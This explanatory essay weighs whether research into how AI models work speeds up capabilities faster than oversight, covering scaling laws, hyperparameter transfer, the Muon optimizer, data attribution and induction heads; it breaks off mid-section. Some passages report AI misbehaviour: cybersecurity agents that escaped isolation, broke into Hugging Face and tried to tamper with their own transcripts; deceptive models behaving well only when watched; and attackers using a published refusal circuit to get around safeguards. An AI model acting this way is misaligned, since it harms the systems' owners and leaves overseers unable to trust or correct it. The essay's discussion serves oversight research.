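# When Better Understanding of AI Models Speeds Up Capabilities Faster Than Oversight: Judging the Risk and Deciding What to Disclose

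## Why understanding models better could be dangerous

Research that explains how AI models work can help people oversee those models, but it can also help developers build more capable ones. Researchers call a gain in capabilities (what an AI system can do) a capability externality when it comes from research with another purpose, such as safety. Since the early 2020s, some have worried that these gains could outpace gains in oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system is doing and why, and to correct or stop it. Others think oversight would gain more, since poor understanding is the main reason people oversee AI badly today.

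### How developers train a model, and what they don't know about it

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program compares each prediction with the word that came next, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough text, the predictions become good, and the network has picked up grammar, facts, some ability to write code and much else that nobody explicitly programmed.

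Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe such a system by four components: the architecture (how the operations fit together), the data, the task (a measure L of the network's error) and the learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Engineers must choose η and many other settings, called hyperparameters, before the run begins.

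A model gains most of its capabilities in pre-training, a long first training run on internet text. Developers then train it further on chosen examples of helpful and harmful behaviour. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) points out that this later safety training uses the same technique with different data.

Simon and colleagues stress that a model's builders can write down every equation and record every weight at every step. The builders still struggle to understand the result because it is so complex. Daniel Kunin, one of that paper's lead authors, draws a comparison with civil engineering in *Learning mechanics* (2026), an interview by Imbue, an AI company that supports the research. A bridge engineer designs the bridge itself, whereas a machine-learning engineer designs a process that produces the model, so nobody can easily tell how a choice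 at the start affects the product at the end. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Basic understanding is knowledge of how and why models work, and it covers the trained models, their data and the algorithms that train them. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example about a trained model. Anthropic's researchers practise mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs. When someone asks their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern of activity representing "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers call these patterns features and the chains they form circuits. They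 have found only a small fraction of them. They identified over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

For data, an example would be knowing which documents gave a model a particular skill. For algorithms, an example would be knowing why elaborate learning rules such as Adam and Muon, which developers use to train large language models, consistently beat the plain rule above. Simon and colleagues list the fundamental reason as an open question, and answering it might help people design a better rule.

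### The case for worry

The argument that such knowledge could be dangerous has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A better understanding of models, their data and their training algorithms helps developers build stronger models.
2. Developers put that understanding to use for capabilities sooner than for oversight.
3. Above some level of capability, weak oversight could be catastrophic.
4. So some understanding may do harm if it comes, or spreads, too early.

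The conclusion applies only to some findings, and a finding that would be dangerous this year could be harmless once oversight has caught up.

To test whether understanding builds stronger models, one would look for improvements that came after an explanation, in models of the size that companies train, and ask whether trial and error would have found them about as soon. Simon and colleagues offer scaling laws (formulas fitted to predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power) and hyperparameter transfer (tuning the settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one). In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford adds the long study of attention, the mechanism by which a network relates parts of a text to one another, and credits that study with numerous fundamental improvements.

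*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, is much more skeptical. The reviewer had talked to deep learning engineers and came away thinking that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. The reviewer makes an exception for hyperparameter transfer, but thinks people could have worked it out by experiment or from a toy model anyway. Jamie Simon says in the Imbue interview that the technique was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both accounts can be true, since a widely used technique may owe little to the theory behind it. The record so far supports the premise for a few findings and is inconclusive for most. It is also a poor guide to how much the next finding will matter. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's technology chief, thinks theory might make training 10% more efficient and go no further, or might show that the field's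 whole approach is wrong.

Whether capabilities benefit first depends on how long a finding takes to reach a training run and how long it takes to reach a working monitor or audit. The incentives favour the training run. Simon says large laboratories have whole teams working on the science of scaling because the company that does it better could have the better model after the next run. Companies seldom benefit from oversight that quickly. Barez and colleagues warn of a widening gap between what models do and what people know about how they do it. One tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with nine billion weights, and it still cannot be used on the largest models.

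A gap between AI capabilities and oversight is, by itself, weak evidence that interpretability research speeds up capabilities. Capabilities may be growing faster because companies buy more chips, with interpretability findings contributing nothing. Oversight can also sometimes make money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers want an explanation for each decision.

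The premise about catastrophe has the highest stakes, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, examines a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems, and so do the research faster. The paper concentrates on advances in software (data, algorithms and code), which basic understanding would improve. The key quantity is r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Historical data on three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about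 a year and a half.

People would have to oversee all this while taking less and less part in it. Chan and colleagues describe a case where oversight has already failed. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

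That incident is evidence of weak oversight, but it was far from a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues also list several things that could slow the loop, such as training runs that take months however clever the researchers are, or a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give people time, and it might speed up safety research too. Better measurements of r and of how much computing power experiments need would do most to strengthen or weaken this premise, but the companies hold most of the data.

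### From differential development to the debate of 2023

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that no one can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-copying machines should come before the machines themselves.

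In that early statement, Bostrom counted a development that advances offence and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception for countries one trusts. By that reckoning, a finding about how models work is worrying only if it helps capabilities more than oversight. He also listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, since it could help with other dangers. Many people who now invoke his principle want AI capabilities to come later. People can therefore agree that the order of development matters and still disagree about which technologies are protective.

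Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recount in a summary of their 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, that the idea circulated for years mainly in a small community. In the preprint, they recast it as a principle for governments and other institutions. They cited low-emission energy, which governments already favour because it replaces something more harmful, and asked officials to influence the relative timing of technologies in other fields too.

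Around then, safety researchers began applying the principle to their own work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, traces the fear that interpretability could accelerate capabilities to Hendrycks and Mazeika in 2022 and to Soares and Kross in 2023. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) praised the research but wanted researchers to keep it private if it could significantly advance capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, asked how much of it, and which kinds, people should publish.

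The comments under these posts show how little evidence anyone had. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw no reason to think interpretability was especially likely to raise capabilities, and thought caution made sense only where someone had a specific suspicion. Another thought capability gains were easier to achieve than understanding and attracted more people. A reader of Soares's post knew of only two papers, both from one laboratory, in which interpretability had improved language models, and most progress seemed to this reader to come from tinkering. But the same reader had since heard an argument that developers may turn to interpretability for ideas as models, and therefore tinkering, become more expensive.

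The 2024 review lists other harms, including stronger attacks on models and misplaced trust in them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, someone publishes the circuit a model uses to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker with access to that model can then write requests that avoid it. This makes an existing model less safe without making the next one more capable, so the remedies differ from those for research that speeds up capabilities.

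### The case for more understanding, sooner

Amodei accepts that oversight is in a race with the models and draws the opposite advice from it. In his view many of the dangers of AI come from not being able to see inside. A developer who fears that a model deceives people can watch how it behaves, but a deceptive model would behave well when watched. A developer who fears misuse can add filters, yet finds the ways around them only by stumbling on them one at a time. Ignorance also keeps the dispute about AI risk from ever being settled. When Amodei wrote, in April 2025, he could point to no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power outside somewhat artificial experiments, and he thought interpretability the likeliest way to get some. (The Hugging Face break-in has since given the worried side something more concrete.)

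Amodei's remedy is a kind of brain scan that developers would run on a model before releasing it. Anthropic tried the idea on a small scale. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. Amodei bet that reliable diagnosis of very advanced models would arrive within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. According to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, current methods still explain only a fraction of what models do, and auditors who find no circuit for deception may have looked in the wrong place.

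Amodei's essay does not discuss whether interpretability findings could speed up capabilities. It treats AI's advance as inexorable, but the order of events as something people can change. If that is right, there is much less reason to worry, since one more finding would hardly change the pace of capabilities and could still help oversight a lot. But Amodei also says that a lead of one or two years could decide whether the "brain scan" for models works in time. By his reasoning, a finding that brought powerful AI forward by some months would do real harm, because it would leave less time to get the brain scan working. Much of the disagreement is about whether a given finding can speed up AI that much.

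Hoogland defends understanding by comparing AI with the steam engine, which people built before they understood the science and could not make safe until they did. There is also a good argument for openness, separate from the argument for doing the research. Barez and colleagues grant that attackers can exploit interpretability but see no justification for restricting the research, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. However, they have attacks on models in mind, and their list of interpretability's risks does not include making models stronger. One reader of Soares's post argued that tools get good when thousands of people use them, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone can look inside their models and does. Imbue funds theory because it wants AI to be easier to build openly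 and harder to monopolise. Anyone proposing secrecy has to address the risk of monopoly in particular, because secrecy would leave the knowledge with whoever already has it.

### The same knowledge on both sides

Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting a theory of deep learning. The scientific reasons concern intelligence itself, since the principles by which artificial networks learn may help explain how brains work. The practical reasons are better performance from the same data and computing power, faster training and less tuning. On safety, they argue that governments can hardly regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could give firm foundations to mechanistic interpretability, which still lacks an agreed definition of a feature. They add that people will need a theory humans can read unless they trust AI systems to police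 themselves.

The practical and safety reasons for understanding models call for the same knowledge. The paper lists less tuning, predictive tools for designing datasets and foundations for AI safety in a single sentence on what would make the theory useful. A method that predicts what a network will learn from a body of text would let a developer choose text that produces a model that programs better. It would also let the developer identify and leave out documents that teach a model about biological weapons. Simon and colleagues count data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, among the practical benefits that theory has begun to support. Kunin, in the Imbue interview, recommends it for regulation and copyright disputes. Barez and colleagues list both data attribution and the analysis of scaling laws among promising ways to keep dangerous abilities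 out of a model. These uses overlap because, as Hoogland points out, data controls both a model's capabilities and its values. Anyone who publishes such a method for oversight therefore also makes it available for improving capabilities.

Better understanding need not help capabilities and oversight at the same time, and the theory of training seems to be helping capabilities first. Simon and colleagues cite practical help that theory already gives, but their claims about safety are mostly about what a theory could do. *Quick Paper Review* notes that this kind of theory doesn't try to explain the algorithms inside any particular network, so nobody should expect an auditing tool from it. Mechanistic interpretability may well be different, since it studies the finished model that an overseer has to judge.

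### The decision

Suppose someone has a finding like this, such as an explanation of why Muon beats the plain learning rule, or a way to tell which documents taught a model a skill using little compute. They can publish it in full, delay publication, share it with a few people or keep it to themselves. A laboratory must also decide how fast to use it in its own training runs. A funder faces a similar choice before the research starts, and an official may have to judge someone else's choice afterwards.

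The right decision in such a case depends on the particular finding, so general arguments for openness and for caution can't settle it. Whoever holds the finding has to work out how it could lead to a stronger model, whether through training and data or through knowledge of a model's internal workings, and then estimate how large the gain would be and how much sooner it would come. They also have to estimate how much the finding would help oversight, and when. They can sensibly decide what to disclose and how fast to move only after comparing the two estimates. No single holder controls all of this, which is partly why Chan and colleagues want governments to see inside the companies' research and to develop ways of constraining its pace.

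## How findings about training and data make models stronger

Before a large training run, which is usually too expensive to repeat, a developer has to choose the size of the model, the amount and kind of text, and the learning rule and its settings. A finding about training makes a model stronger by improving one of these choices. Four such findings have a long enough record to judge. In one, theory came before the practical improvement. In another it came after, and in the other two its role was mixed.

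### Scaling laws

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and in about four more operations to work out the correction. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text.

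Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute. They concluded that developers should train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, as Porian, Wortsman and colleagues recount in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, yet both trained on roughly the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 used.

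Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights. In one method they held compute fixed and varied the size of the model. The losses formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. In another they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

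E is the unpredictability of text itself, which even a perfect model could not remove. A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size N, and B/D^β is the error from the limited amount of training text D. For a fixed amount of compute C, the model size that minimises the loss L grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). Kaplan and colleagues had estimated a at 0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.5, which means that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

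*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the original Chinchilla paper's fitted constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the original paper's other two methods. The corrected constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085, β = 0.366) give about 20.

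Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 tokens per parameter anyway when they tested their theory. They trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. The losses in this table come from applying the corrected formula to both models, and the test scores are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
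|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Error from finite size (A/N^α) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Error from finite text (B/D^β) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

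Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its error a little, but training on more text nearly halved the error from too little text. Even a small difference in loss matters, because most of the loss is E, which nobody can reduce, and the rest falls slowly. By the same formula, a model of about 46 billion weights, with a better balance of size and text, would match Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute. On MMLU, Chinchilla also beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, and did so more than a year before that date. Because it was smaller, it cost much less to run than Gopher.

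The better split doesn't fully explain those scores. Chinchilla was also trained with a newer optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different mix of text and a more precise copy of its weights. In a smaller trial, the changes in optimizer and precision helped noticeably. Still, the finding clearly made models stronger. It did not reduce toxicity, one of the few safety-related properties that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, since Chinchilla produced toxic text about as often as Gopher did.

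This took surprisingly little understanding. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's result to the learning rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate falls during a run. Porian and colleagues tested that in 2024 by reproducing Kaplan's law and correcting one thing at a time. On one dataset they started with a = 0.86. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70, and shortening the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60. Fixing the schedule lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting for each model, they reached 0.52 without a falling schedule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan counted weights in very small models.

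So careful measurement was enough for developers to use the correction for two years before anyone could properly explain why the earlier law was wrong. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why loss follows a power law at all. The episode also complicates the worry that publishing such findings speeds up capabilities, because a published finding about training arguably held models back from 2020 to 2022 by leading developers to build them too big.

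Developers adopted the new ratio quickly both times because they could change it without writing new software. Few now aim for 20 tokens per weight. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users would rather train a small model for much longer. Meta's eight-billion-weight LLaMA 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes newer scaling laws that account for running costs and data quality, and researchers have fitted others to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

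The method itself is still in use. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applies it to an unusual kind of network that computes with brain-like pulses. A law fitted to small models predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model with ten times the compute, and the actual loss was 2.76.

These findings gave overseers a way to forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and registered those predictions before training ended. The predictions were good except on the easiest group of problems, where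 GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI wrote that forecasts like these matter for safety, because people can prepare for a model if they know roughly what it will be able to do. However, OpenAI mainly wanted predictable scaling because tuning a giant model directly is too expensive for anyone. The forecasts, which OpenAI had before anyone else, were largely a by-product of a tool for building better models.

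An overseer also needs to forecast abilities, which is harder than forecasting loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task scores in existing data closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that scores on several popular benchmarks follow a simple law when the ratio of tokens to weights is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network, trained on the histories of public models, whose forecasts for 66 tasks were off by about two percentage points on average.

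That would be good enough for many purposes, but these are familiar tests on which smaller models already have some success, and an overseer worries most about abilities that smaller models don't show at all. Similarly, OpenAI had to leave out the hardest HumanEval problems because it could not estimate very low success rates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that further training after pre-training can shift a model's abilities a lot with no change in pre-training compute. A forecast made from pre-training alone can therefore go out of date before the model is released.

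### Hyperparameter transfer

A scaling law helps a developer choose a model's size and the amount of training data, but not the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the model learns slowly and wastes compute. If it is too high, training can become unstable. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best rate changes as the model grows, so a developer can't find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple network from 256 units per layer to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate moved by about a factor of ten, and that the small network's best rate worked very badly on the large one.

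A toy network shows why. Let it have one layer of n units and compute

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

In the usual setup, each u starts as a random number of size about 1 and each v as one of size about 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ is about 1 in size however wide the network is. In one training step, each v changes by an amount proportional to its own u, say g·u, which adds g(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) to the sum. Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels, and the added part is about g·n. The same step therefore changes the sum 32 times as much in a network of 8,192 units as in one of 256.

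Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would stop the jolt, but a very wide model would then barely learn to represent individual words. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layer that represents words needs steps that don't shrink as the model gets wider.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, the maximal update parametrization (μP), sets each layer's starting weight size and learning rate separately, so that one step changes every layer's activity by about the same amount at any width. In the toy network, each v starts at size 1/n and learns at a rate of 1/n, while each u learns at a rate of n. The part that used to grow as g·n then stays at about g. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate for the middle layers' matrices is inversely proportional to width, and the rate for the input layer stays the same. The best overall rate hardly changes as the network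 grows, so a developer can find it on a small model.

"Tensor Programs V" chose training settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights by searching for good settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million weights, and copying them over. The entire search used 7% of the compute of one pre-training run of the large model, whereas testing a single combination of settings on the large model would have taken a full run. The tuned model beat the published 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 on most of the tests shown and was comparable to the version twice its size.

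That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The tuned model handled word positions differently from the original, and the team trained it at higher precision after running into numerical problems. When they retrained the original for a fairer test, they accidentally kept the old handling of positions. The loss was 1.98 for the tuned model and 2.03 for the retrained original, but an unknown part of that gap is not due to tuning. The evidence that the search takes little compute is much better than the evidence that it produces a stronger model.

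Here the theory came before the practical technique. *Tensor Programs V*, the fifth paper in a series on the mathematics of very wide networks, describes itself as the first major practical result of the earlier papers. Developers seem to have adopted the technique very quickly, partly because several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and partly because the team released a software package. Jamie Simon's remark that developers used the technique heavily around the time of GPT-4 fits with that.

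Whether developers needed the theory is less clear. Porian and colleagues, following an approach from the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured the best learning rate and batch size on several small models and fitted power laws to them. A developer can also use this method to estimate roughly what settings a larger model needs, without knowing why the best rate changes. This supports the suspicion in *Quick Paper Review* that people could have got the same result by experiment. But Yang and colleagues argue that a very wide network in the usual setup does worse than one in μP even at its own best learning rate, because no single rate suits all of its layers, so a developer who only fitted a curve would miss the gain from μP.

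Since 2022, researchers have extended the approach from wider networks to deeper ones, and Simon and colleagues list further extensions that remain to be done. The theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why settings transfer so well between networks of finite width.

μP has helped oversight only indirectly. Forecasts about a large model based on small ones work best when the large model is as well tuned as the small ones, and μP makes that easier to achieve. Under μP, wider networks also did at least as well as narrower ones at nearly every point in training, which was not true of the usual setup. Both effects would make an overseer's forecasts more dependable, but an overseer outside the company would need the company's small-model results to benefit.

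### The Muon optimizer

For nearly a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW as their learning rule. Both give each weight its own step size, based on the recent history of its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and treat the weights as a long list of unrelated numbers. Muon, a newer learning rule, uses the fact that the weights between two layers form a matrix, which acts on its input as a whole.

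In outline, for a weight matrix W with gradient G, each step is

M_new = 0.95 M_old + G

W_new = W_old − η · orth(M_new)

M is a running total of recent gradients, which smooths out noise. Like any matrix, it can be written as a set of directions, each with a strength. A few directions are usually very strong and the rest are weak, so an ordinary step would mostly follow the strong ones. The operation "orth" keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to about 1, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which chips do very fast.

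A theoretical argument supports this choice. If a step may change a layer's output by only a limited amount, whatever the input, the step that lowers the loss most is, to a first approximation, given by the orthogonalised gradient. Jeremy Bernstein, one of Muon's creators, worked out a derivation along these lines. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training networks, now offers his rule for scaling the steps as an option.

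Theory and tinkering are hard to separate in the case of Muon. Simon and colleagues count it among the "theoretically motivated optimizers", but its creators developed it in public speed contests on small models, and the full reason it works so well remains an open question. A later paper, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), proves in a simplified setting that loss falls faster with more data under Muon than under the plain learning rule, and finds the same pattern in a language model of 100 million weights. This helps explain why Muon beats the plain rule. It doesn't settle why Muon beats AdamW, which developers would otherwise use, because AdamW also beats the plain rule.

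Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon as open code in late 2024. They reported that it got over 30% more out of each training example and added less than 3% to the running time. Within months the Chinese company Moonshot AI had adapted it for large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the step size for each matrix. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam, which means a developer could get the same loss with about half the compute, or a better model with the same compute. Moonshot also published a 16-billion-weight model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, along with snapshots saved during training.

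Muon went from a blog post to a leading company's main model in well under a year. Publication was much of the reason, since each developer could start from the last one's code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Kimi K2 used a variant that prevents sudden jumps in the loss, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without one. With Moonshot's scaling rule, which PyTorch also includes, developers can keep the learning rate they had already tuned for AdamW.

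All of these companies describe their methods. Companies that don't may also have adopted Muon, or may have had something as good before 2024, in which case publishing Muon mostly helped their competitors catch up. The public record doesn't show whether either is true, which makes it much harder to judge how much sooner a published finding brings stronger models.

The size of the saving also depends on what a developer is short of. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained small models with both rules from identical starting points. Muon won every comparison when both rules had the same amount of data. When both had the same amount of time, Muon won for image models but lost for language models, because the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time. That share may be smaller for larger models, though whether Muon's gains hold at scale is a separate question. Still, a developer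 short of text could value Muon more than one short of chips.

Muon does not seem to have helped oversight. It may even have made oversight slightly harder, because a scaling law fitted to models trained with one optimizer can be inaccurate for models trained with another. An official who relied on older curves would have underestimated what a given amount of compute would produce.

### Choosing and tracing the data

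Data selection means deciding which documents to train on, in what proportions, and how many times to repeat each. Chinchilla's data mix is a fairly typical early example. Hoffmann and colleagues took 45% of the tokens from a broad collection of web pages, 30% from books and only 1% from Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia is small, they trained on it 3.4 times, but they used only 13% of the available computer code.

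The formula for L(N, D) treats all tokens alike, although their quality varies. Besiroglu and colleagues mention DeepSeek's finding that, with higher-quality text, the best split between model size and data shifts towards larger models and fewer tokens per weight. *InfoLaw* (2026) develops a scaling law that accounts for both quality and repetition. Developers can use such laws to estimate from small runs whether to repeat good text or add worse text, which used to be a matter of judgement.

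Data attribution goes further and asks what each document did to the model. The simplest version follows from the plain learning rule. A step on document z moves the weights by −η∇L_z, where L_z is the loss on that document. To a first approximation, this changes the loss L_t on some test t by

−η ∇L_t · ∇L_z

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the document lowers the loss on the test. Each document's gradient contains billions of numbers, so practical methods have to compress it. They also have to correct for everything else the model learned along the way. Simon and colleagues note that some of these methods draw on the neural tangent kernel, which uses dot products like this one to describe very wide networks mathematically.

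A developer who can score documents can train on the ones that score best. In *DsDm* (2024), Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry estimated how much each document in a large collection of web text would help on a few target tasks, then trained models of up to about a billion weights on the most helpful documents. Across a range of other benchmarks, this improved the models about as much as doubling the compute would have. The usual practice, choosing text that resembled high-quality sources, sometimes did no better than choosing at random.

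That saving is about the same as Moonshot reported for Muon, though in much smaller models, and scoring the documents also takes compute. People filtered data by rules of thumb for years before anyone had a theory of it, so theory followed practice for selection in general, but for attribution theory came first, or at least contributed much to the methods.

Attribution is also the finding in this group that could help oversight most, because the calculation is the same for any test. If t is a set of answers in which the model deceived someone, a developer can use the scores to find the documents that may have taught it to deceive, then remove them as a safeguard.

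It is hard to establish how quickly developers adopt a new data selection method, because they disclose little about how they build their datasets. OpenAI left dataset construction, training method and model size out of its GPT-4 report, citing both competition and safety. Researchers who publish a better selection method can expect the large laboratories to read it, but may never find out whether those laboratories used it or already had something better.

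## How findings about a model's internal workings make models stronger

Findings about a trained model's internal workings usually lead to stronger models less directly than findings about training do. Someone works out how a network does something useful, and someone else then designs a network that does it better or more efficiently. Mechanistic interpretability has only a few well-documented cases of this, and people on both sides of the debate cite the same ones.

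The cases differ in how much the finding contributed to the improvement. A finding inspires an improvement if it draws engineers to a problem or persuades them that the problem matters. It guides an improvement if it gives them tests or design choices that they use. It is necessary if engineers would not have made the improvement at around the same time without it. Engineers' acknowledgements are decent evidence that a finding inspired or guided their work, but poor evidence that it was necessary, because that depends on what other people were about to try. Necessity matters most to anyone worried about timing, because a finding that wasn't necessary speeds up the improvement only a little.

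### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the results into weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on token j is

w_j = exp(q·k_j) / (exp(q·k_1) + … + exp(q·k_n))

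The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by w. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Since the head compares every token with every earlier one, a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described a simple algorithm that pairs of attention heads carry out. The text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada" can serve as an example, with each word treated as one token.

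1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. "Lovelace" now carries the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, working on the final "Ada", searches for tokens that carry this information and finds "Lovelace".
3. The later head copies "Lovelace" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word.

The later head is the induction head. It completes any pattern of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B], even when the pattern includes a name that never appeared in the training data. Olsson and colleagues suggested that looser versions of the same algorithm account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. Induction heads formed early in training,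 just when this score suddenly improved. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

Later work has strengthened the case somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on an artificial sequence task, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with three billion weights got much worse but still beat chance, so larger models may have other ways of doing the task.

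Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning for safety reasons. It makes a model's behavior after a long text harder to anticipate, and they hoped that understanding it would help. Nine months later, a group at Stanford used the finding to design a new kind of language model.

### H3 and Hyena

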